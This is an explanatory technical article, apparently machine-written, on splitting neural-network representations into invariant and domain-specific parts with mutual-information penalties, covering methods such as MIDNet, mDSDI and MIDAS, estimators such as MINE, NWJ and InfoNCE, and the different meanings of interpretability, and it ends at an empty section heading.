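# Separating Invariant from Domain-Specific Features with Mutual Information, and Whether the Result Is Interpretable

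## What does it mean to split a representation into an invariant and a domain-specific part?

Neural networks often learn from data that come from several sources, such as X-rays from several hospitals, speech from several microphones, or drawings and photographs of the same objects. Such a network learns both what the inputs show and the marks that each source leaves on them. Researchers have developed training methods that separate this information into an invariant part, which all sources have in common, and a domain-specific part, which is peculiar to each source. Some of these methods penalise the mutual information between the parts, which is zero exactly when knowing one part gives no information about the other. A classifier that uses only the invariant part should then keep working when the source changes. Many researchers also hope that a person inspecting the network could tell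 what each part represents.

### A classifier on a second device

A small example is training a network to identify the standard views in fetal ultrasound, such as the abdomen, brain, femur and lips. In *Mutual Information-based Disentangled Neural Networks for Classifying Unseen Categories in Different Domains*, Meng, Matthew and colleagues (2020) trained an ordinary network as a baseline on images from one GE machine. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier, was 0.77 on new GE images. On images from a Philips machine, it was 0.70 for abdomen and brain views and 0.67 for femur and lip views.

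Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in 40 networks trained on one collection of ultrasound images (*Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*). Accuracy fell at a second site with similarly advanced scanners, and fell again on images from less advanced scanners in African clinics. Staff, patients and equipment may all have differed between these collections, so the scanners may not explain the whole loss.

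The damage can be much larger than an average score suggests. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, moved a chest X-ray network from the hospital where it was trained to Stanford Hospital. They measured how well it ranked patients with a finding above patients without it, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Averaged over eight findings, the score fell only from 0.857 to 0.824. But a classifier also needs a cut-off above which it flags a finding, and with the old cut-off, the share of edema cases the network flagged fell from 42.4% to 0.8%. Moving a model can also increase false alarms. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 comparison across hospital datasets, describes models that mostly kept catching true cases at new institutions but wrongly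 flagged more patients.

A data point's domain is the source or condition it comes from, and the domain label is written d. In the ultrasound example, d is the machine. Domain shift is a difference between the data a network learned from and the data it is used on. *From Adults to Children* (2026) lists the usual medical causes: scanners, acquisition protocols, institutions, patient populations and the period when a hospital collected its images. Meng and colleagues sort the resulting shifts into changes in how the inputs look, changes in how common each category is, and changes in what a given feature implies about the category. Splitting a representation addresses the first kind. It does not by itself correct a classifier for a disease that is three times as common at the new hospital.

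### Encoder, parts and probes

The encoder is the part of a network that turns an input x, such as an image, into a list of numbers called the representation, z. To split the representation, researchers divide this list into two parts, so that z = (z_c, z_d). The invariant part, z_c, should hold what is common to all domains, and the domain-specific part, z_d, should hold what is particular to one. In ultrasound, for example, the outline of a femur belongs in z_c, and the contrast and grain typical of a Philips machine belong in z_d. Other papers call the two parts "shared" and "private", or "content" and "style". These names describe what each part is meant to hold, but only training can make z_c invariant.

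To find out what information a representation contains, researchers freeze the encoder and train a separate classifier, called a probe, to predict some property from the representation. Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* with 18 public image networks, none of which was trained to identify the scanner. Their results show that ordinary training leaves a lot of domain information in a representation. From the networks' representations of chest X-rays, a linear probe identified the right manufacturer out of 15 for 85.7% of images, whereas always guessing the most common manufacturer would have been right for 31.9%. The probe also identified the right institution out of 37 for 46.6% of images, compared with 20.3% for always guessing the most common one.

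In the same experiment, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues also replaced each representation with a list of its similarities to 1,024 reference X-rays. Accuracy at predicting the manufacturer fell to 63.1%. The replacement may have removed some information, since the similarity measure ignores the length of the vector, and it may have left some in a form that a linear classifier cannot use. A successful probe proves that the information is there, but we can't conclude from a failed one that it is gone, because the probe may be too weak to find it.

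Leakage is information in the part where it does not belong, such as the manufacturer in z_c or the anatomy in z_d. The term has a related sense in work on concept-based models, which first predict concepts that people have named and then use them to make the final prediction. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron (2025) use it for unintended information in the learned concepts. They score leakage between concepts and the final task separately from leakage from one concept to another.

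Confounding makes leakage hard to avoid. It is a correlation in the training data between the domain and the label that the network should predict, written y. Suppose a hospital sends nearly all its severe cases to one scanner. A network can then get most answers right by recognising the scanner, and it will fail wherever the habit is different. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, built this situation on purpose, with chest X-rays in which the presence of fluid around the lungs matched the patient's sex in 95% of training images. (Sex plays the role of the domain there, in place of a scanner.)

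### Mutual information

Mutual information puts a number on how strongly two variables depend on each other. For the two parts of a representation it is

I(z_c; z_d) = E[ log₂ ( p(z_c, z_d) / ( p(z_c) p(z_d) ) ) ]

The numerator is the probability, or probability density, of finding these two values together in one image. The denominator is what that probability would be if z_c came from one image and z_d from another drawn at random. E is the average over real images. If certain values of z_c occur with certain values of z_d more often than they would by chance, the ratio exceeds 1 for those pairs and the average log ratio is above zero. This average also equals the uncertainty about z_d minus the uncertainty that remains once z_c is known. Logarithms to base 2 give the answer in bits. Many papers on neural networks use natural logarithms, which give it in nats, and one nat is about 1.44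 bits.

Two yes-or-no labels are enough for a worked example. Let y and d each be "yes" half the time, and let them agree in 95% of cases. Each of the two agreeing combinations then has probability 0.475, each of the two disagreeing ones has 0.025, and chance pairing would give every combination 0.25. The formula becomes

2 × 0.475 × log₂(0.475 / 0.25) + 2 × 0.025 × log₂(0.025 / 0.25) ≈ 0.88 − 0.17 = 0.71 bits

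A shorter calculation gives the same answer. The uncertainty about y is one bit before we observe d and h(0.05) afterwards, where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the binary entropy, the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability p. Since h(0.05) is about 0.29, the labels share 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits. At 75% agreement they share only 0.19 bits, and at 50% none. At 5% agreement they again share 0.71 bits, because d predicts y just as well when the two nearly always disagree. But a classifier that had learned to rely on 95% agreement would fail badly on data with 5% agreement.

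Most of the later argument relies on three properties of mutual information. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) presents them as background to its tests of estimators.

- Mutual information is zero exactly when the two variables are independent. Ordinary correlation offers no such assurance: if a number is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, its correlation with its own square is zero, although it determines the square completely.
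- Invertible re-coding of either variable leaves mutual information unchanged. Someone could rotate z_c, so that every new coordinate mixes all the old ones, and I(z_c; z_d) would stay the same.
- Processing cannot increase it. For any function g, I(z_c; g(z_d)) is at most I(z_c; z_d). This is the data processing inequality.

Penalising the mutual information between z_c and z_d can remove domain information from z_c because of the data processing inequality. If z_d determines the domain, so that d = g(z_d), then I(z_c; d) can be no larger than I(z_c; z_d). If training drives I(z_c; z_d) to zero, no probe can predict the domain from z_c better than chance. The argument fails if z_d doesn't determine the domain. For example, if z_d were a constant, the penalty would be zero even if z_c kept all its information about the scanner.

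The inequality also implies that confounding limits how independent the two parts can be. If z_c determines y and z_d determines d, the parts must share at least as much information as the labels do. When the labels agree on 95% of the data, that is 0.71 bits. If an encoder's parts share less than this on the training data, at least one of them does not fully determine its label.

### Four claims behind the word "interpretable"

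People who call separated features interpretable may be making any of four claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

In the most modest sense, a split is interpretable if a person can name each part as a whole, such as anatomy for one block and the device for the other. A direct check would hold the anatomy fixed, change the device, and see whether z_c changes. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) turns this check into a definition: content and style are separate if, when the content is fixed, no change of style affects the content part. The style part may still respond to content. Mutual information is a stricter criterion because it is symmetric, so it counts anatomy in z_d as much as device in z_c. The check also needs matched images, which hospital data seldom include. Meng and colleagues, for example, collected their GE and Philips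 images independently, with no pairs. The alternative is a mathematical guarantee that training recovers the right block, but a person would still have to name that block. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) gives the example of principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most, which are well defined but often have no meaning to people.

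A claim about decoding is easier to test. The claim is that the named property can be read from its own part and that other properties cannot. With two parts and two labels, this takes four probes. The probes for y on z_c and for d on z_d should succeed, while those for d on z_c and for y on z_d should do no better than chance. If y and d agree in 95% of the test data, a z_c that contained only y would still predict d with 95% accuracy. Müller and Berens therefore probe their networks on test images in which the two labels are uncorrelated.

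Clean editing means that changing one part of the representation changes only the named property in the output. For instance, exchanging z_d between two ultrasound images should alter the texture and leave the femur unchanged. Good decoding does not establish this. A probe measures which properties correlate with a value, whereas an edit passes a new value through the rest of the network, which may use it for several things at once. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found such a gap in two language models. It generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and located internal features that mostly predicted just one of these properties. Altering a single feature inside the running model often changed several of the four. These features came from a different technique, so the result does not show how often split representations have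 this problem, but it does show that clean editing cannot be inferred from clean decoding. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes the same point about verbal descriptions of features, which can distinguish the inputs that activate a feature from those that do not without confirming the feature's causal role. *Disentangled Skill Representations for Predictive Human Modeling* (2026) separately measures how well each slice of a representation predicts its intended skill and whether swapping the slice changes only the targeted features of a person's trajectory.

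The most demanding claim is that a person can interpret the individual coordinates inside a part. Whitney (2016), in *Disentangled Representations in Neural Models*, calls a representation interpretable if a person can predict what a change in it would do, as anyone can picture a chair turned by 90 degrees. Whitney distinguishes this from disentanglement, which means that each independent cause of variation has its own place in the representation. For example, the best single variable for forecasting share prices might blend news coverage, consumer confidence and guesses about the central bank. Even if this blend were a true and independent cause of price movements, people would find three separate variables easier to follow.

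This claim needs its own evidence, as rotating z_c shows. The rotation doesn't change the mutual information with z_d, a newly trained linear probe performs as well as before, and swapping the whole part has the same effect once the decoder undoes the rotation. But a coordinate that tracked femur length may now track a mixture of many features. Only a test with people can show whether they understand the coordinates, and the result may depend on who they are. Marconato and colleagues point out that the word "intraepithelial" may be essential in an explanation for a doctor but incomprehensible to the patient.

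## Which training losses produce the split?

A network can bring the mutual information between z_c and z_d to zero without separating any features. If the encoder outputs the same numbers for every image, both parts are constant and I(z_c; z_d) = 0. Random noise unrelated to the image has the same result. To prevent this failure, called collapse, researchers combine the mutual information penalty with other losses (quantities that training minimizes) that force the parts to carry information.

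### What the other losses rule out

Four such losses are common. For label prediction, a classifier has to predict y from z_c. For domain prediction, a second classifier has to predict d from z_d. For reconstruction, a decoder, which turns a representation back into an input, has to rebuild the image from both parts together. Finally, an alignment loss is small when z_c looks the same in every domain. The full objective is a weighted sum:

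L = λ_y L_label(z_c) + λ_d L_domain(z_d) + λ_r L_rec(z_c, z_d) + λ_a L_align(z_c) + λ_I Î(z_c; z_d)

Here Î is an estimate of the mutual information, and the researchers choose the weights λ. Most methods leave out one or two of the terms, and which ones they leave out affects the split. The table lists some unwanted ways to fill the two parts, with the losses that penalise each. It assumes that y and d are independent and that each part can store the whole image.

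| z_c holds | z_d holds | Losses that penalise this |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | nothing | label, domain, reconstruction |
| the whole image | nothing | domain, alignment |
| the whole image | the domain | mutual information, alignment |
| the label | the whole image | mutual information |
| the label | the domain | reconstruction |

Only the mutual information penalty stops z_d from duplicating the label (fourth row). However, a method that combines this penalty with label prediction and reconstruction, but omits domain prediction and alignment, can minimise all three losses while leaving all the scanner information in z_c (second row).

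Under confounding, no way of filling the parts satisfies every loss. Take the earlier example, in which y and d agree in 95% of cases and share 0.71 bits. If z_c holds no information about d, then

I(z_c; y) ≤ I(z_c; d) + I(z_c; y | d) ≤ 0 + H(y | d) ≈ 0.29 bits

where H(y | d) is the uncertainty about y that remains once d is known. The invariant part can then hold at most 0.29 of the one bit needed to predict y perfectly on the training data. The weights decide how much of that accuracy the network gives up for the sake of independence.

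### Three uses of mutual information

Papers on this subject use mutual information for different purposes, often under the same name.

Penalizing I(z_c; z_d) keeps the two parts from overlapping. The penalty needs no domain labels, but other losses must put the domain information into z_d.

Lowering I(z_c; d) directly reduces the domain information in z_c. It requires a domain label for each image but no domain-specific part. Domain-adversarial neural networks (DANN), a widely used older method, have the same goal and train the encoder to produce features from which a domain classifier can't identify the domain.

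The remaining use of mutual information is to maximize it between the invariant parts of two domains, or of two views of the same thing. This requires paired data, such as the picture, sound and transcript of a video clip. X-rays of different patients at two hospitals have no such pairing, and pairing them at random gives a true mutual information of zero whatever the encoder does. Pairing images at random within the same category helps, but such pairs share at most the information in the label, which is log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits for six equally common ultrasound views. Maximizing mutual information on these pairs therefore makes z_c encode the category and little about the individual image.

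### From orthogonality to mutual information

The basic design predates the mutual information penalty. Bousmalis and colleagues introduced Domain Separation Networks in 2016, with one shared encoder, a private encoder for each domain and a shared decoder. They trained the network on label prediction, reconstruction and a loss that made the shared features similar across domains. They also added an orthogonality penalty, the sum of the squared inner products between shared and private features, to keep the two sets different. Like ordinary correlation, this penalty responds only to linear relationships.

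In 2019, Peng and colleagues used a neural estimate of mutual information to separate the features in domain-agnostic learning, which transfers a classifier from one labelled domain to several unlabelled ones. *Domain2Vec* (Peng, Li and Saenko, 2020) reuses the estimator and adds classification losses. The network first learns to predict the category from z_c and the domain from z_d. Training then freezes both classifiers and adjusts the features so that the domain classifier fails on z_c and the category classifier fails on z_d. A reconstruction loss preserves information by having the decoder reproduce features from an earlier stage of the network, so it never has to produce an image.

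Domain2Vec also uses z_d to compare domains. Peng and colleagues averaged z_d over all images in a domain and combined the result with statistics of image texture to get one vector per domain. The distance between two vectors was meant to predict how well a classifier trained on one domain would work on the other. Category information in z_d would distort this comparison, because two domains could look similar merely because they contain the same objects.

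### MIDNet

Meng and colleagues developed MIDNet for the fetal ultrasound problem described earlier. Two encoders process the same image, one producing z_c and the other z_d. Five losses train the network, with these weights in the first ultrasound experiment:

- Reconstruction, weight 1: the squared difference between the image and the decoder's version of it.
- Classification, weight 10: a loss that is small when the classifier, working from z_c, gives the correct view a high probability.
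- Mutual information, weight 0.0001: an estimate of I(z_c; z_d) from a critic, an auxiliary network that learns to tell true pairs of parts from shuffled ones.
- Alignment, weight 10: the squared distance between the z_c of a source image and the z_c of a target image showing the same view.
- Mixing, weight 10: the classifier's error on blends of two images, for which the correct answer is the same blend of their labels.

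The mixing loss uses unlabelled images, which were 70% of the training data. The network's own predictions serve as their labels.

The mutual information term could still matter despite its tiny weight, because the losses are in different units. However, Meng and colleagues tried weights of 0.0001, 0.0005 and 0.001, and the smallest worked best in both ultrasound experiments.

MIDNet has no domain prediction loss, so nothing requires z_d to reveal the domain. Reconstruction does give z_d some content, but the decoder also receives intermediate layers of the z_d encoder through direct connections. The penalty covers only z_c and z_d, not what passes through those connections. By the reasoning in the table, removing the domain from z_c then depends mostly on alignment. *Learning Generalizable Features Across Domains by Disentangling Representations* (Meng, Rueckert and Kainz, 2020), an earlier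 version of the work, already stated that separate parts are not enough, because separation does not align the source with the target.

The alignment loss can also remove differences between images of the same view. It compares images of different fetuses, since no fetus appears in matched images from both domains. For two independent images of the same category, one from each domain, the expected squared distance is the squared distance between the domain averages plus the variance within each domain. Training can reduce this distance by bringing the averages together, as intended, or by removing the variation within each domain. At the minimum, every femur image has the same z_c, which suits a classifier but can't distinguish one femur from another.

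Training alternates between two updates. The first adjusts the critic to raise its estimate of the mutual information, which brings the estimate closer to the true value. The second adjusts the encoders, decoder and classifier to lower the weighted sum, which includes that estimate. The earlier version of the published formula has a minus sign in front of the estimate, which is right for the critic, and the later version drops it, which is right for the encoders. The critic and the encoders therefore push the same estimate in opposite directions, even though MIDNet has no domain classifier and Meng and colleagues call it non-adversarial. They present its non-adversarial training as an advantage in stability over methods such as DANN.

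### How much the mutual information term helped

The main test was whether MIDNet could recognise views missing from its target-domain training data. The first experiment used images from one model of GE machine. The source domain was images without acoustic shadows (dark streaks where tissue blocks the sound), and the target domain was images with them. Training covered six views without shadows and three of those views with shadows, and the test used the other three with shadows. In the second experiment, the source domain was images from a GE machine and the target domain was images from a Philips machine. Training covered four views from GE and two of those views from Philips, and the test used the other two from Philips.

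| Method | F1, unseen views with shadows | F1, unseen views on Philips |
|---|---|---|
| MIDNet | 0.740 | 0.838 |
| without mutual information | 0.709 | 0.791 |
| without alignment | 0.603 | 0.226 |
| without mixing | 0.660 | 0.796 |
| DANN | 0.553 | 0.561 |
| Ordinary network with altered training images | 0.708 | 0.723 |

Removing the mutual information term lowered F1 by 0.03 to 0.05. Removing alignment lowered it by 0.14 in one experiment and 0.61 in the other, as one would expect if alignment contributes the most. In the shadow experiment, an ordinary network trained with random changes of contrast and brightness, plus dropout (randomly switching off units), did as well as MIDNet trained without the mutual information term.

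With shadows, the term raised recall, the share of each view's images that the network found, from 0.660 to 0.727. But it lowered precision, the share of the network's answers that were right, from 0.826 to 0.783. On the Philips images, both improved.

Meng and colleagues give no spread over repeated training runs, so it is unclear how much of a 0.03 gap is due to chance. The recall figures in the shadow experiment are all multiples of 1/150, which suggests 50 test images for each of the three views. If so, the improvement in recall amounts to ten images out of 150, and another sample of images could easily have halved or doubled it. The term helped in both experiments, which is some reason to believe it has a real but modest benefit. The clearest gain was on the two Philips views used in training, where F1 was 0.743 with the term and 0.502 without it.

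DANN probably scored low because the task is unusual. It matches the overall distribution of features in the two domains, but the target training data contained only half of the shadowed views. Matching three views to six pulls some of them towards the wrong category. On the shadowed views it had seen in training, DANN scored 0.664, close to MIDNet's 0.681.

MIDNet's performance on unseen views depended on both the training loss and the source data. Meng and colleagues added a triplet loss, which pulls images of the same view together and pushes different views apart. It improved F1 on views seen in training but lowered it on unseen ones, to 0.688 with shadows and 0.661 on Philips images. Their plots suggest that the seen views moved into space that the unseen ones would otherwise have occupied. MIDNet also did poorly on unseen views when they swapped the two machines, using the smaller Philips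 collection as the source.

### What A-distance and t-SNE can show

Higher F1 does not prove that the domain has left z_c, so Meng and colleagues also measured A-distance. They trained a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, to tell the two domains apart from the features, and converted its error rate ε into

A-distance = 2(1 − 2ε)

A classifier that guesses between two equally common domains has ε = 0.5 and gives a distance of 0. A perfect classifier gives 2, and one with a 10% error rate gives 1.6. The distance is therefore a domain probe's accuracy, rescaled. In both experiments, the distance between the domains was larger in z_d than in z_c, and the distance in z_c was smaller when training included the mutual information term.

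These comparisons support the claim that the term made the domain harder to read from z_c, but, as with any probe, they do not show that the domain became impossible to read. The measure can also err in the other direction, because a z_c that held only the view would still give a distance above zero if the two domains contained different mixtures of views.

Their other evidence comes from t-SNE, a method that plots high-dimensional points in two dimensions and tries to keep close neighbours together. With the mutual information term, points from the GE and Philips machines overlapped more, and points from the same view formed tighter clusters. A t-SNE plot can reveal a failure, since separate clusters for the two machines would mean that z_c still depends strongly on the machine. Overlap is weaker evidence that z_c no longer carries this information. A few coordinates may still identify the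 machine to a probe but have too little effect on which points are neighbours to show in the plot.

### Keeping the domain-specific part

MIDNet's classifier uses only z_c. In *Exploiting Domain-Specific Features to Enhance Domain Generalization*, Bui, Tran and colleagues (2021) argued that this wastes information. Suppose a network has to tell dogs from fish in photographs and sketches. In photographs, the background helps because fish are often shown in the ocean. Sketches leave the ocean out, so a strictly invariant representation has to drop the background.

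They put this into a theorem. Let X¹ and X² be inputs from two domains. The information in X¹ about the label consists of what X² also provides and a remainder, I(X¹; Y | X²), which they call ε₁. An ideal invariant representation keeps the first and discards the second, so that

I(X¹; Y) = I(z_c; Y) + ε₁

If ε₁ is positive, the invariant part predicts the label less well than the full input. The theorem applies to the source domains. Bui and colleagues acknowledge that the same benefit isn't guaranteed in a new domain, where the background may appear with a different label.

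Bui and colleagues' method, mDSDI, trains z_c against a domain classifier and trains z_d to predict the domain, then gives both parts to the label classifier. It penalizes the covariance between the two parts instead of their mutual information. Zero covariance does not imply independence, though Bui and colleagues treat the two measures as equivalent. They also use meta-learning for z_d, repeatedly holding out one source domain, updating the network on the others, and adjusting it so that the update also helps on the held-out domain.

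Averaged over seven image benchmarks, mDSDI reached 67.9% accuracy in domains absent from training, compared with 66.6% for ordinary training and 67.5% for CORAL, which matches the means and covariances of features across domains. The effect was much larger on a dataset that Bui and colleagues built from handwritten digits, where the full method reached 89.7%, against 81.4% without the covariance penalty and 65.7% with the invariant part alone. But in that dataset the background colour depends on the digit, and the test images reuse backgrounds from training, so the domain-specific part was bound to help. When Bui and colleagues gave the digit 1 a background that had belonged to the digit 2, accuracy on the digit 1 fell by 40%.

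A benchmark with coloured digits shows the same danger. One of its test domains reverses the relation between colour and label seen in training. All 15 methods compared, including mDSDI, scored about 10% there, where guessing between the two classes would score 50%.

In the digit dataset, z_d is useful because it predicts the label, so a person who reads it as "the style of the domain" would overlook that it also contains much of the information about the label. If z_d and the invariant part both fully determined which of ten equally common digits an image shows, they would share at least log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits and could not be independent.

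### A form that needs no critic

Another group of methods uses interaction information to rewrite the mutual information in a form that ordinary losses can bound. For three variables, interaction information is I(A; B) − I(A; B | C), the amount by which knowing C reduces the dependence between A and B. Hwang and colleagues (2020) used it to separate shared from domain-exclusive features. *MIDAS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses it to recognise sentiment in video clips with missing data. It treats text, sound and picture as the domains, each with its own z_c and z_d.

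For any input x,

I(z_c; z_d) = I(z_c; x) − I(z_c; x | z_d) + I(z_c; z_d | x)

The last term is zero if the encoders compute the two parts separately from x, each with its own random noise. Applying the chain rule, I(x; z_c, z_d) = I(x; z_d) + I(x; z_c | z_d), to the middle term then gives

I(z_c; z_d) = I(z_c; x) + I(z_d; x) − I(x; z_c, z_d)

If z_c carries three bits about the input, z_d carries two, and together they carry four, then one bit is in both, like the overlap of two sets.

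Each term on the right has a practical bound. The first two cannot exceed the average divergence between the encoder's output distribution and a fixed bell curve. The third is large when a decoder can reconstruct x from the two parts together. Training can therefore lower the overlap by keeping each part's distribution close to the bell curve while requiring good reconstruction from the pair. The bound also contains the entropy of x, which Wen and colleagues leave out. This is harmless when x is a fixed input, but their x is the output of encoders that are also being trained, so its entropy can change.

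Apart from its weights, the resulting loss is that of a standard variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild its input, with the compressed representation split into two halves. The loss discourages the two halves from both becoming constant, because the decoder could not then rebuild the input. But it does not determine which information goes in which half, and one half may hold none.

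MIDAS combines a penalty on overlap between shared and exclusive parts with several other losses. An alignment loss raises the mutual information between the shared parts of text, sound and picture. Its critic is also trained to distinguish shared parts from exclusive ones, which makes it harder for the two to hold the same content. Another loss requires each shared part to predict whether the sentiment is positive or negative. Wen and colleagues removed the losses one at a time and averaged accuracy over ten levels of missing data. On MOSI, a collection of English opinion videos, the full system classified 71.9% of clips correctly. Accuracy fell to 70.6% without the overlap penalty, 70.8% without the alignment loss, and 71.2% without the reconstruction loss. Without the sentiment prediction loss, it fell to 62.0%, and training failed to converge for some random starting points. As in MIDNet,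 a loss tied to the labels contributed more than the mutual information penalty.

### Recent applications

Researchers still use the penalty in its original role. Mehmood and Barner (2025), in *Disentangled Embedding Through Style and Mutual Information for Domain Generalization*, minimise an estimate of the mutual information between the parts to classify images from unseen domains. They also propose a method that alters image style instead, and report that both methods outperform several earlier techniques on three benchmarks.

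In online shopping, domains are product categories or types of content. *Adversarial Alignment and Disentanglement for Cross-Domain CTR Prediction with Domain-Encompassing Features* (He, Tang and colleagues, 2026) represents each user by a transferable part and a part specific to each domain. The transferable part deliberately includes more than the two domains have in common. For instance, how often someone goes to the gym shows up in their purchases of sports equipment but not of clothing, yet it helps predict which clothes they will like.

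He and colleagues measured how often the item a user had chosen appeared in the system's top ten out of 1,000 candidates. Adding the mutual information penalty to a system that already had alignment raised this rate from 17.3% to 20.3% for sports products and from 18.9% to 22.1% for clothing. Reconstruction raised each rate by less than one further percentage point. These figures are averages over five runs. In a 15-day trial at the retailer JD.com, the complete system increased the click rate by 7.18%. The trial compared it only with the existing system, so the penalty's share of that increase is unknown.

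In *Reinforced Domain Selection for Continuous Domain Adaptation*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) study domains that change gradually, such as digits rotated by increasing angles. Their network adapts from the source to a distant target through intermediate domains, which it chooses using distances between domain-specific features. One loss raises the mutual information between the invariant features of different domains, and the other lowers it between their domain-specific features. Neither loss compares the invariant features z_c with the domain-specific features z_d, although they describe mutual information as ensuring that the two are independent. They also give no rule for pairing images across domains, and mutual information between domains is not well defined without one. Accuracy on rotated digits rose from 50.8% to 81.5% with both losses, and to 93.4% when the network could also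 choose its path. The first gain shows that the losses help adaptation, but it is not evidence that z_c and z_d are independent.

Channel selection has no domain-specific part. In *Learning domain-invariant features through channel-level sparsification for Out-Of Distribution Generalization*, Pei, Yang and colleagues (2026) multiply each channel of a network's representation by a value between 0 and 1, learned so as to lower I(z; d) and raise I(z; y). To avoid collapse, they start with small weights on these terms and increase them once the network has learned something about the categories. On images of lymph node tissue from different medical centres, combining the method with each of four other techniques gave accuracies between 84.3% and 86.6%, compared with 71.6% to 76.1% when the same techniques started from an ordinary network.

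Pei and colleagues also mix image styles during training and penalise redundant channels. They report no run without the mutual information terms, so the contribution of those terms is unknown. The selection step also doesn't necessarily remove information about the hospital. If it multiplies a channel by 0.01, a later layer can multiply that channel by 100 and restore the information.

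## How is mutual information estimated during training?

The formula for I(z_c; z_d) requires the densities p(z_c, z_d) and p(z_c) p(z_d). For learned features, both are unknown because they depend on the distribution of all possible images. In *Mutual Information Neural Estimation* (2018), Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues note that mutual information can be calculated exactly only for discrete variables and for a few known distributions.

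Counting how often each combination occurs is enough to estimate the mutual information between two yes-or-no labels. It doesn't work for two parts of a representation with 64 numbers each, because even sorting every number into "high" or "low" gives 2¹²⁸ combinations, far more than any dataset could cover. During training, the estimate must also have a gradient, so that an update can lower it, and it must stay accurate as the representation changes at every step.

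Most methods therefore train an auxiliary network on true pairs, in which z_c and z_d come from the same image, and shuffled pairs, in which they come from different images to imitate independence. E_true and E_shuf are averages over the true and shuffled pairs. Logarithms are natural unless marked otherwise, so the results are in nats.

### Scoring true pairs against shuffled ones

Belghazi and colleagues' estimator, MINE, starts from any function T(z_c, z_d) that gives each pair a score. Multiply the density of shuffled pairs by e^T, then divide by E_shuf[e^T] so that the total probability is 1 again. The result is a new density r, in which high-scoring pairs are more common. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true pairs and r is the average of log(p/r) over true pairs, and it is never negative. Written out, it is

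KL(p ‖ r) = I(z_c; z_d) − E_true[T] + log E_shuf[e^T] ≥ 0

and therefore

I(z_c; z_d) ≥ E_true[T] − log E_shuf[e^T]

This is the Donsker–Varadhan bound. The two sides are equal when T is the log of the density ratio plus any constant. MINE trains a neural network, called the critic, as T to maximize the right-hand side.

The two labels that agree in 95% of cases share 0.71 bits, or 0.495 nats, of mutual information. The best critic scores an agreeing pair ln(0.475/0.25) = 0.64 and a disagreeing pair ln(0.025/0.25) = −2.30, and the bound then equals the true value of 0.495 nats. A critic with scores half as large gives a bound of 0.413, and one that scores all pairs alike gives 0. A weak critic therefore makes the parts look more independent than they are.

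Belghazi and colleagues get shuffled pairs by permuting one variable within the batch, the small set of examples used for one update. This takes little compute, but the batch gives only a noisy estimate of the average inside the logarithm. The logarithm of a noisy average is too low on average, so the formula subtracts too little. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019) conclude in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* that MINE's estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the mutual information.

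The gradient has a similar bias. Belghazi and colleagues reduce it by keeping a moving average of e^T over many batches, and Poole and colleagues showed that the corrected gradient is exactly the gradient of a different, valid lower bound. *Quantifying Dimensional Independence in Speech* (2026) still uses this correction, with a two-layer critic and a weight of 1% on each new value in the moving average.

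NWJ, named after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, removes the logarithm. Since log x is at most x/e for every positive x, the Donsker–Varadhan bound implies

I(z_c; z_d) ≥ E_true[T] − E_shuf[e^(T−1)]

The best critic is now the log density ratio plus 1. Both terms are plain averages, so a batch gives an unbiased estimate of the bound and of its gradient. But the bound is looser for any given critic. In the example with two labels, the critic with half-sized scores, shifted by 1, gives 0.400 instead of 0.413. NWJ also still exponentiates the scores, so a few shuffled pairs with high scores can dominate the average and make the estimate jump from batch to batch.

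Some methods give up the value in nats for steadier training. Sang, Xia and Hansen (2020), in *DEAAN*, separate a speaker's identity from recording conditions and train their critic as an ordinary classifier of true and shuffled pairs. Its objective, which they derive from the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is

E_true[−log(1 + e^(−T))] − E_shuf[log(1 + e^T)]

The best value the critic can achieve is −2 ln 2 ≈ −1.39 when the parts are independent, and it approaches 0 when the critic can tell the pairs apart perfectly. This value doesn't measure mutual information, but it ranks degrees of dependence, which is enough for a penalty. On speech recorded by distant microphones, the full system had an equal error rate (the point where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common) of 5.2%, compared with 6.5% for a network fine-tuned on the same data. The full system also included an adversarial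 alignment loss, so the penalty's share of the gain is unknown.

### Picking the true partner

InfoNCE turns estimation into a multiple-choice question. Take a batch of K true pairs. For the z_c of one image, the critic scores all K candidates for z_d, and a softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The estimate is

Î = log K + average of log( probability given to the true partner )

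If the critic cannot distinguish the true partner from the other candidates, it gives each of the K candidates a probability of 1/K and the estimate is 0. If it always gives the true partner a probability of 1/4 among 128 candidates, the estimate is ln 32 ≈ 3.47 nats.

Since no probability exceeds 1, the estimate cannot exceed log K. With K = 128 candidates, the ceiling is 4.85 nats, or 7 bits, and doubling it would take 128² = 16,384 candidates. *Symmetries and phase diagrams with real-space mutual information neural estimation* (2021) was not constrained by this ceiling, because the physical systems in it share at most a few bits. Two learned parts that both describe the whole image may share far more. An encoder could then remove a lot of shared information while the estimate stayed near its ceiling, so the penalty would provide little training signal for removing it.

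Poole and colleagues describe NWJ as having high variance and InfoNCE as having high bias. Later estimators are designed as compromises between the two. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) modifies InfoNCE so that, with very many candidates, changing one setting moves it smoothly from the Donsker–Varadhan bound, which is the tightest, to NWJ, which is the loosest.

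### An upper bound from a learned conditional

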